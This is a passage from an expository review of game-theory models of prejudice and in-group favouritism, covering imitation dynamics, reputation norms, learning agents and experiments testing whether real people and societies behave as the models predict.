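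In the two-group model, a tolerant newcomer to a fully intolerant population always fails. Tolerance recovers more easily here, partly because several unprejudiced people can exist at once and partly because a group doesn't condemn members who help outsiders. But it also needs some outside influence, because people who can choose whom to deal with drift towards their own group. A society that wanted to reduce prejudice in this way would have to keep people meeting outsiders even when they would rather not.

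### A hierarchy that both groups accept

In Whitaker and colleagues' simulations, people favour their own group. Copying can also lead both groups to favour the same group. In *Imitating the winner leads to discrimination*, Jensen and Bornholdt (2017) placed 10,000 simulated people on a square grid, where each deals with four neighbours. Everyone has a permanent blue or green label, and there are no reputations. People can help everybody, nobody, only blues or only greens. Each time someone helps a neighbour, the helper loses 1 and the neighbour gains b.

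Occasionally a person copies a neighbour's strategy. The probability of choosing a neighbour with earnings p is proportional to e^(wp), where w, called selection pressure, measures how strongly people prefer to copy neighbours who earn more. At w = 0 they choose a neighbour at random, and at very high w they almost always choose the one who earns the most. One time in a thousand, a person picks a random strategy instead.

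Four outcomes are possible. If b is above 4 (the number of neighbours) and selection pressure is low, nearly everyone helps everyone. If b is low, nobody helps. If selection pressure is high, everyone in a region helps only people with the local majority's label when b is above about 4, and only people with the local minority's label when b is slightly below 4. Transitions between outcomes are sharp once w exceeds about 0.03.

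A rule that hurts a quarter of the people can spread among all of them. For example, b could be 5 and someone could have three blue neighbours and one green one.

| Everyone's strategy | A blue earns | A green earns | Average in a region that is three quarters blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Help only blues | 17 | −3 | 12 |

Helping only blues lowers average earnings by a quarter but produces the richest individuals, whom others are most likely to copy. At w = 0.1, a person is about seven times as likely to copy a blue neighbour who earns 17 as a green one who earns −3. Greens also copy blues, so they keep helping blues and refusing to help each other.

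The hierarchy differs from mutual intolerance mainly in how greens behave. When both groups are intolerant, each helps only its own members. In the hierarchy, greens help blues but not each other. The hierarchy persists because people compare themselves with neighbours of either label. A green who copies a rich blue adopts the strategy but cannot acquire the label that makes it profitable. A green who helped nobody would earn 0 instead of −3, so in the two-group model, where people compare earnings only within their own group, greens who stopped helping blues would become more common.

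Ordinary in-group favouritism has no advantage in this model, because nobody can receive help from neighbours without giving any back. Martinez-Vaquero also found a poor group that prefers the rich group that shuns it. A bias in reputations caused that preference, whereas in this model imitation is enough to produce it.

Making help more valuable does not restore equal treatment. Jensen and Bornholdt worked this out for a line of people who are all blue except one green in the middle. People on one side help everyone, people on the other help only blues, and the boundary between them moves at random as neighbours copy each other. The boundary tends to settle where discrimination covers the green person when

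e^(2w) > 1 + tanh(wb),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as wb grows. Discrimination therefore needs a w above 0.24 at b = 3 and above 0.33 at b = 5. However large b becomes, a w above 0.35 is enough. The published version, *Imitating the winner leads to discrimination in spatial prisoner’s dilemma model* (2019), adds an exception. If blues and greens alternate perfectly along the line, selection pressure makes no difference, and the transition always lies at b = 2.

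Equal treatment would probably return after a hierarchy has formed if people became less eager to copy the rich and b was above 4. Under those conditions, every simulation reached nearly full cooperation, even though nobody helped at the start. Jensen and Bornholdt didn't test this directly by making people less eager to copy the rich in a population that already had a hierarchy.

The result depends on people copying success, which is doubtful. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) found little or no evidence that people in games of this kind copy more successful opponents. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, people playing such a game on a grid settled at a level of cooperation that never appeared in simulations where everyone copied the best neighbour.

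### Fair norms for a majority and a minority

People may also learn to discriminate because the norms around them reward it. Smit and Santos therefore looked for norms that lead to both cooperation and fairness in their population, where the majority group makes up 90%. They measured cooperation as the share of meetings in which the donor helps. They measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's, so a population in which nobody helps counts as perfectly fair.

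Researchers tested all 256 pairs of second-order norms, with one norm for acts within groups and one for acts between them. Each of the two groups can follow any of 16 strategies, which makes 65,536 combinations of norms and strategies.

In Smit and Santos's model, no stable combination pairs a group that ignores labels with one that uses them. Smit and Santos conclude that if one whole group refuses to discriminate, discrimination can become unstable for everyone, though instability alone doesn't show which group would change. In the two-group model, by contrast, a tolerant and an intolerant group can coexist. The results probably differ because everyone in Smit and Santos's model accepts the same reputations, so nobody sees all outsiders as bad.

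A norm that treats both groups alike always leads to fairness, though sometimes because hardly anyone helps. A norm that treats them differently can still lead to fair cooperation, and when it doesn't, the majority can be the group that does worse. For example, when people use shunning within groups and stern judging between them, solving the published equations shows that 98% of the minority has a good reputation but only 84% of the majority does. At a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 10, the minority then earns about 18% more than the majority.

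The majority suffers because 90% of its meetings are internal, and in those meetings one member's bad reputation spreads to everyone who deals with that member. If people swap the two norms, the minority does about 2% worse. Its members mostly meet majority members, nearly all of whom are good, so shunning rarely harms them.

Smit and Santos repeated the stability analysis with majorities from 52% to 90%. As the majority grew, stable combinations remained stable under norms that treat the groups alike, and so did those in which the minority never helps. The combinations that became unstable all relied on judging insiders and outsiders differently. A norm that treats the groups alike is therefore the safer choice for a society whose group proportions may change.

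### Agents that learn by trial and error

The stability analysis shows which states last but not whether a population would reach them. To study that, Smit and Santos simulated 45 majority and 5 minority agents learning over 250,000 meetings under a fixed norm. Each agent estimates the payoffs of helping and refusing in four situations, defined by whether the recipient's reputation is good or bad and whether the recipient belongs to the agent's own group. It usually picks the option with the higher estimate but sometimes tries a random one. A donor attributes any cost to the act it has just performed. A recipient attributes any help it gets to its own most recent act as a donor, so agents can learn that a good reputation is beneficial.

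The table compares the most cooperative stable state with the average of 50 learning runs, at b/c = 10 and with 1% errors.

| Norm within groups | Norm between groups | Help, stability analysis | Help, learning agents | Fairness, stability analysis | Fairness, learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Stern judging | 97% | 65% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Stern judging | Shunning | 97% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.73 |
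| Stern judging | Simple standing | 97% | 61% | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Shunning | Stern judging | 85% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Simple standing | Simple standing | 97% | 9% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Image scoring | Image scoring | 0% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Under both methods, image scoring within groups ruins cooperation and stern judging supports it. Simple standing is among the best norms in the stability analysis, but agents who learned under it helped no more often than those under image scoring, where the little remaining help is probably mostly random experimentation. Smit and Santos conclude that learners need strict norms. They also suggest that the results may differ because the agents' reputations and strategies change at the same speed, whereas the stability analysis lets reputations settle before strategies change.

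Even under stern judging, agents helped in only 65% of meetings on average, less than Smit and Santos's description of the norm as consistent would suggest. That average combines runs that ended very differently. When agents used stern judging within groups and simple standing between them, the runs fell into three patterns, each about equally common. On average, the worse-off group earned little more than half as much as the better-off one. Both theories of the norm's merits therefore hold only for populations that happen to learn the right strategy.

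The benefit-to-cost ratio has little effect on whether a fair state is stable when it is between about 1.2 and 10, but it does affect whether learning agents reach such a state. At lower ratios, they need enough cooperative agents at the start. If they don't reach a fair state, tolerance can still recover if someone introduces enough agents who ignore group labels and help those with good reputations. This is similar to the coordinated change that would free the two-group model from full intolerance.

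Agents built on language models can also learn favouritism by watching how their group behaves. According to *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), they mostly conform to what they have seen, but an individual's reputation overrides this tendency.

Smit and Santos keep the norm fixed while strategies change. Researchers know much less about norms that compete, as Murase and Hilbe (2024) point out in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes a model by Xu and colleagues in which norms evolve together with action rules. Norms that lead to the same behaviour, as stern judging and simple standing can, replace one another by chance until cooperation collapses. A fair norm could disappear in the same way, without anyone gaining from dropping it.

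## Do real people and societies behave as the models say?

Real people and societies behave only partly as the models say. People help their own group more than others, and they judge a person partly by whom that person helps, as the models assume. But researchers have rarely seen people condemn a member of their own group for helping an outsider, which is the rule that separates intolerance from favouritism. The predictions about hardship, minorities and inequality have weaker support, because most of the evidence comes from surveys and historical records of attitudes and violence, which don't show who refuses to help whom.

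### Do people judge a donor by the recipient's reputation?

All of the leading eight norms require onlookers to know something about the recipient, and researchers disagree about whether people use this information. Manfred Milinski and colleagues found that it made no difference to players' decisions, and suspected that tracking it takes too much memory.

Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, thought that people might save effort by tracking reputations only inside their own group. They sorted 604 people in Japan into two groups by their choices between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. Psychologists call these minimal groups because they have no history and mean nothing outside the experiment. Participants then read 16 scenarios from a giving game in which the recipient gets three times what the donor gives. The scenarios varied whether the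 donor and the recipient each belonged to the participant's group, whether the donor gave, and whether the recipient had given in the previous five rounds. Participants rated each donor from 0 (bad) to 100 (good).

Donors who refused a recipient with a good record scored about 16 points lower than donors who refused one with a bad record. Among donors who gave, the recipient's record made a difference of only about 4 points. Participants thought well of almost anyone who helped, badly of people who refused a recipient with a good record, and neither well nor badly of people who refused one with a bad record. This pattern falls between image scoring and simple standing, and is far from stern judging, which condemns helping people with bad records.

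Group membership mattered less than Tateishi and Imada had expected. When donors helped, the recipient's record counted for about 6 points more if both people were insiders than if both were outsiders, but it counted equally in both cases when donors refused. Tateishi and Imada call this partial support for their hypothesis and conclude that people use the recipient's reputation both inside and outside their group.

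One result faintly resembles intolerance, which in the two-group model means ignoring an outsider's record completely. When an insider helped an outsider, the outsider's record affected the rating about 4.5 points less than a fellow insider's record would have. For refusals, Tateishi and Imada compared only pairs of insiders with pairs of outsiders, so the comparison doesn't show how people judge an insider who refuses a deserving outsider. In Masuda's model, perfect favouritism lasts only if insiders excuse that refusal.

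Participants' stated willingness to give also conflicted with their judgements. When Tateishi and Imada asked whether they would give money to each donor, participants were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one. All of the leading eight imply the reverse, and so did the participants' own ratings. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation, though they suggest that Japanese participants may dislike people who are too generous. The answers involved no real money. In an earlier experiment by Gary Bolton and colleagues, where participants played the game, people who had refused a bad recipient received more help than people who had refused a good one.

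### Why do people favour their own group?

In a meta-analysis of many experiments, people helped insiders more than outsiders by 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. This means that a randomly chosen person dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than a randomly chosen person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, against 50% if groups made no difference. The effect is larger when each person's earnings depend on what the other does (0.42) than when one person decides how much to give (0.19). The pooled results also suggest that people give extra help to insiders rather than act with hostility towards outsiders, which fits the distinction Brewer drew between the two.

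The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi attributed favouritism toward one's own group to reputation. In his theory, called bounded generalised reciprocity, people assume that help given within their group will eventually be returned by someone in it, but that help given to outsiders will not. They therefore expect insiders to help them, and they care more about looking good to insiders. The main rival is social identity theory, in which people treat the group as part of themselves and like to see its members do well. According to Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, Yamagishi's side explains favouritism mainly by beliefs about what others will do, while the other side explains it mainly by preferences about who should benefit.

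Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune tested whether people favour insiders to protect their reputation. They used the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the recipient has no say. The dictator always knew the recipient's group, but the recipient learned the dictator's group only in some versions of the game. If reputation is the motive, favouritism should disappear when the recipient cannot know that the gift came from an insider, and Yamagishi and Mifune found that it did. Other researchers have found favouritism even in fully anonymous games, though some found it was weaker there.

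Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour*, tested whether people favour their own group more when their choices might become known. Each participant made 40 decisions about whether to improve another person's odds in a lottery, sometimes for free and sometimes by giving up £1 or £3 of a starting £18. In half of the decisions, the recipient might later learn the participant's choice and group, and in the other half the recipient would never find out. Participants helped members of their own group more than outsiders, and they helped more when the recipient might find out, but that possibility did not increase the favouritism. The samples were small, with about 30 people in each of two studies after the researchers excluded 21 of the original 80.

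*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports the same result from a far larger experiment, in which 18,411 people in 42 nations cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners, whether their decisions were private or public. People do help more when others are watching, but this seems to apply to insiders and outsiders alike, a pattern researchers have reported in a comparison of 17 societies.

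The strict version of Yamagishi's theory looks wrong, since people favour their group even when nobody will know. The evolutionary models can largely accommodate this finding. They explain why a behaviour spreads, and people who acquired a habit because it usually benefited them could keep to it in the laboratory, where it doesn't. Everett and colleagues describe the favouritism they found as an intuitive rule of thumb.

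Individuals also vary widely around these averages. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* includes a new analysis of the 42-nation data, in which 48% of people cooperated more with compatriots, 32% cooperated more with foreigners and strangers, and only 20% treated everyone the same. Some of these differences are probably chance, because anyone who chose slightly different amounts for different partners would count as favouring somebody. Still, real groups look more like the mixed groups that Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta left unsolved than like their uniformly tolerant or intolerant ones. Their model also has no counterpart to the large minority who prefer outsiders.

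### Does anyone condemn insiders who help outsiders?

The closest thing to a direct observation of what the models predict comes from South Africa. In *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism* (Igwe and Durrheim, 2024), students played a game in two groups of four. In each of 30 rounds, every player gave one token to any player they chose. Some of the players were computer programs that always gave to a random member of the other group. The students believed that all the players were human, and at the end they rated how fairly each one had played, from 1 to 5.

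| Who was rated | Rating from their own group | Rating from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 3.48 | 3.11 |
| Programs that gave only to the other group | 3.10 | 3.26 |

Students rated programs in their own group about as low as human outsiders. They also gave these programs about 36% fewer tokens than they gave human members of the group, after adjusting for the number of each. Igwe and Durrheim conclude that the programs earned a bad reputation by breaking a norm of favouring one's own group.

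That could be the fourth rule of intolerance, but there is a simpler explanation. The programs never gave anything to their own group, so a student who repaid generosity and had no opinion about outsiders would still have given them less. Each player also had only one token per round, so giving it to an outsider meant not giving it to an insider. In the donation game, by contrast, helping an outsider takes nothing from anyone in the donor's own group.

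Igwe and Durrheim's second study favours the simpler reading, that students in the first study had objected to being neglected. The new programs predicted who was likely to return a gift, and gave to an insider if no outsider seemed likely to return one. They still sent about 70% of their tokens to the other group, so an intolerant player would have kept condemning them. But members of the programs' own group no longer gave them significantly fewer tokens than they gave humans, and in one set of groups gave them more.

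The strongest evidence against the rule involves groups that really do dislike each other. Simpson, Montgomery and Melamed (2023), in *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members*, placed 1,073 American Democrats and Republicans in 40 networks. In each round, participants chose how much to give each partner, who received double the amount, so helping had the benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 that many of the models use. Every four rounds, they could drop one partner and propose a link to someone new. Participants could see each other's party in only some of the networks, and in those the researchers varied what a person's reputation recorded. The table shows how segregated the networks became, using an index of how far links between the parties fell below the number expected by chance.

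| What participants could see about each other | Segregation by party, compared with networks that hid party |
|---|---|
| Party, and average gifts to everyone | 0.39 higher |
| Party, and average gifts to the person's own party only | 0.43 higher |
| Party, and separate averages for gifts to each party | 0.15 higher, not statistically significant |

The separate averages worked best. Participants cooperated more from the first round, and they preferred to link with members of their own party who had a record of treating the other party well. If partisans condemned members of their own party for helping the other, separate averages should have worked worst, because they show who has given that help. With one average for everyone, a person who was generous only to their own party looked mediocre, and participants seem to have fallen back on party labels.

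Simpson and colleagues caution that their participants had come to earn money and that both sides gained from cooperating. Partisans might be harsher in a contest over political power, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and the researchers cite work in which people who retaliate against an enemy group gain status in their own. The experiment also had only about ten networks in each condition, so it could have missed a modest rise in segregation under the separate averages.

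The third rule, approval for an insider who refuses an outsider, has a little more support. In an experiment by Harris, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), *Is it a Norm to Favour Your Own Group?*, one person divided money between members of two groups and could not keep any of it. Other people could then pay to reduce that person's earnings. Members of the favoured group tolerated favouritism, while members of the other group often punished it. Observers who belonged to neither group did not care enough to pay. But tolerating favouritism is weaker than approving of it, and the experiment shows little about how a group treats members who are generous to outsiders. *What is the Nature and Social Norm*, which reports a related experiment in Thailand and the UK, comes closer to that question. Thai participants favoured their own group significantly more in one of the treatments with punishment than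 in the one without. They may have feared that their own group would punish them for being even-handed.

Outside the laboratory games, people sometimes think worse of someone for helping the wrong person. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of being helpful, describes Americans who judged people harshly for helping strangers instead of family. It adds that observers may also think less of people whose help benefits a rival group or puts the observers' own group at a disadvantage. Much of this disapproval seems to depend on someone closer to the helper having gone without.

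People are also less strict than the first rule, which is never to help an outsider. According to *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, participants in two online games punished selfish outsiders more often and more severely than selfish insiders, but were no quicker to drop an outsider as a partner. This pattern held for minimal groups and for groups that disagreed about a political issue. Dropping a partner is more like withholding help in the donation game than punishment is, so people's bias may be clearest in punishment, which the two-group model leaves out.

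### Does hardship make people intolerant?

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta say their results agree with what researchers have observed. They cite work on the increase in lynchings of Black Americans in hard times, and on the rise of fascism and anti-Semitism in Germany between the world wars. They also cite a 2002 article by the political scientist James Gibson for the general claim that economic stress is one of the main predictors of intolerance.

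The lynching evidence goes back to 1940, when the psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears compared yearly lynchings with economic conditions and found more lynchings in bad years. In 1998, Donald Green, Jack Glaser and Andrew Rich reexamined the figures. They pointed out that lynchings did not surge when the Great Depression struck, which is when the theory most strongly predicts a surge. They also found little sign of a link between unemployment and hate crime in New York City in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

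Even a solid link between lynching and poverty would fit the model poorly, because in the model hardship makes minorities intolerant first. In both the South and Germany, the historians describe hostility from a majority towards a minority. Lynch mobs came mainly from the white population, the larger and more powerful group in the South as a whole, and Jews were less than 1% of the German population. Under stern judging, intolerance could enter a group that made up 90% of the population only if almost nine in ten attempts to help failed, no matter how little the help was worth.

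The mechanism also differs. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta describe the historical cases as typical predictions of scapegoat theories, in which frustrated people turn on a group they can blame. Nobody in their model is frustrated or blames anyone for the hard times. Scapegoat theories predict a rise in violence during a depression, so such a rise doesn't show whether people also stop helping outsiders because a good reputation has lost its value, as the model describes.

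The model also associates hard times with a low benefit-to-cost ratio, and some experimental evidence bears on this. In the lottery task, Everett and colleagues varied the recipient's expected benefit for each pound the participant spent, using ratios of 1, 1.33 and 3. People favoured insiders to the same extent at all three ratios. They also favoured insiders both when their money raised someone's chance of winning and when it lowered someone's chance of losing, which is closer to helping a person in trouble.

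This counts against the idea that people become more biased as soon as help is worth less. It doesn't directly contradict the model, because 40 decisions in one sitting can't show which habits would spread through a population over years. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about the crises in Stewart and Raihani's model, where stereotypes become more negative after help loses value. The samples were large enough to detect moderate effects but not small ones.

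The 42-nation experiment casts further doubt on the idea that hardship is a strong cause of bias. Countries differ greatly in how often people are able to help each other, so we would expect bias to differ greatly too, but it was similar everywhere. However, the experiment measured favouritism towards compatriots, and a country's poverty may be a poor guide to the stress on the participants.

The prediction about hardship therefore remains untested as the model states it. The historical correlations are disputed, and they concern violence rather than shunning. No experiment described here made people's attempts to help fail at random and then checked whether they began to shun another group.

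### Are minorities the first to turn intolerant?

Testing this would require changing only the relative size of the groups. Harris and colleagues deliberately gave both groups the same number of recipients because they thought that people in a minority might favour their own group more, which the model also implies.

The limited evidence comes from disadvantaged groups and points the other way. Espín, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, studied 194 young adults in a mentoring programme in Andalusia, southern Spain. Of these, 112 had grown up under legal guardianship, which carries a stigma in Spain, where people associate it with crime and drug abuse. Each participant played a prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous person from their own training centre and with another from a different centre. Participants could look around the room and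 guess how many people in their own centre had grown up in care.

Overall, they showed no preference for their own centre, and 68% made the same choice for both partners, but their choices depended on the make-up of the room. Espín and colleagues scored each person's favouritism from −1 (cooperating only with the other centre) to 1 (cooperating only with their own). Going from a room where nobody shared a person's background to one where everyone did raised the score by about 0.49 for people who had not grown up in care and lowered it by about 0.52 for people who had. Both groups were less willing to cooperate when their partner was more likely to have grown up in care.

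Psychologists explain such behaviour by saying that people at the bottom of a hierarchy often absorb its low opinion of them. Espín and colleagues cite similar findings among Romani people in Spain and children of East Asian descent in Canada. This is the opposite of a minority favouring its own members. The study isn't a clean test of the model, however. People who grew up in care were a majority of the participants, although they are a small minority in Spain. They also differed from the others in status, which the basic model doesn't include. The prediction about group size is still untested, but these findings are a reason to doubt that it holds for real, stigmatised minorities.

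### Does inequality breed intolerance?

The best-known evidence for this comes from the sociologists Robert Andersen and Tina Fetner, who in 2008 compared attitudes to homosexuality in 35 democracies. Tolerance tended to be lower where income inequality was higher. Economic development was associated with more tolerance among professionals and managers, but had no apparent association with tolerance among the working class. Martinez-Vaquero cites such work to support his claim that inequality may matter at least as much as income, and mentions Brexit and the rise of far-right populism.

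These are correlations between countries, and countries with very unequal incomes also differ from others in religion, education, politics and other ways. In the model, inequality is the gap between the two groups that may turn on each other, whereas Andersen and Fetner measured the gap between rich and poor households. A country could have a huge gap between rich and poor but none between gay and straight people, or the reverse. Finally, people's survey answers about homosexuality may not match whether they would help a gay neighbour.

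The model's oddest claim about inequality is that poor people may prefer to help a rich group that shuns them. This claim has some indirect support beyond Hackel and Zaki's experiments. Martinez-Vaquero notes that experiments have found this attitude, at least when people don't share a social identity. The Spanish participants who had grown up in care also preferred partners from the better-regarded group, although that group didn't shun them outright. But they had no record of anybody's past behaviour, so their preference must have come from a stereotype, whereas in the model it comes from watching who manages to help.

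Martinez-Vaquero's charts and the published equations disagree about whether the richer or the poorer group turns intolerant first. None of this evidence bears on that question, or on his advice to redistribute wealth early. He cites experiments in which a significant part of society would accept redistribution, especially when people see clearly how unequal things are and the scheme is fair and efficient. Those experiments concern support for redistribution and don't show that it would prevent intolerance.

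### Do strict norms protect, and is intolerance permanent?

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta hoped that others would test whether societies with stricter ethics resist intolerance better. That test requires knowing which norms real people follow, which existing experiments don't quite show. To tell the three families of norms apart, researchers would have to show people a bad donor meeting a bad recipient, but Tateishi and Imada described only the recipient's record.

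Still, participants gave only a neutral rating to someone who refused to help an undeserving recipient, so this kind of refusal may do little to repair a bad reputation. That would put people closer to family III, which intolerance cannot enter in the model. But participants were also lenient towards anyone who helped the undeserving, so "strict" does not describe their judgments well.

Favouritism in the laboratory fades quite easily. In the networks of Democrats and Republicans, people in every condition ended up treating the other party almost as well as their own. But where people could see only one average score, or only gifts to a person's own party, they rearranged their links by party in the early rounds, and the networks were still segregated after the favouritism had largely gone. This lasting separation after a brief bias is a mild version of what the two-group model predicts.

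Participants in the Spanish training centres had been enrolled for up to 74 weeks. Those who had grown up in care favoured their own centre more the longer they had been there, while the others favoured it less. Espín and colleagues see this as a sign that the stigmatised group felt more at home, but length of stay never overcame the effect of the stigma. They compared people at different stages of the programme and did not follow the same people over time, so those who stayed longest may have differed from the start.

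None of these groups began in full mutual intolerance, the state that is a trap in the model. Real societies have come closer to it, and some have recovered. In the United States, for example, lynching had become rare by the middle of the twentieth century, but laws, migration and politics had all changed in the same decades. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta claim only that better economic conditions would not be enough by themselves, so a historical recovery could contradict them only if prosperity alone had changed. Simpson and colleagues cite a review of attempts to reduce hostility between American partisans, which similarly concludes that no single measure is likely to work, because people's beliefs, relationships and institutions all keep the hostility going.
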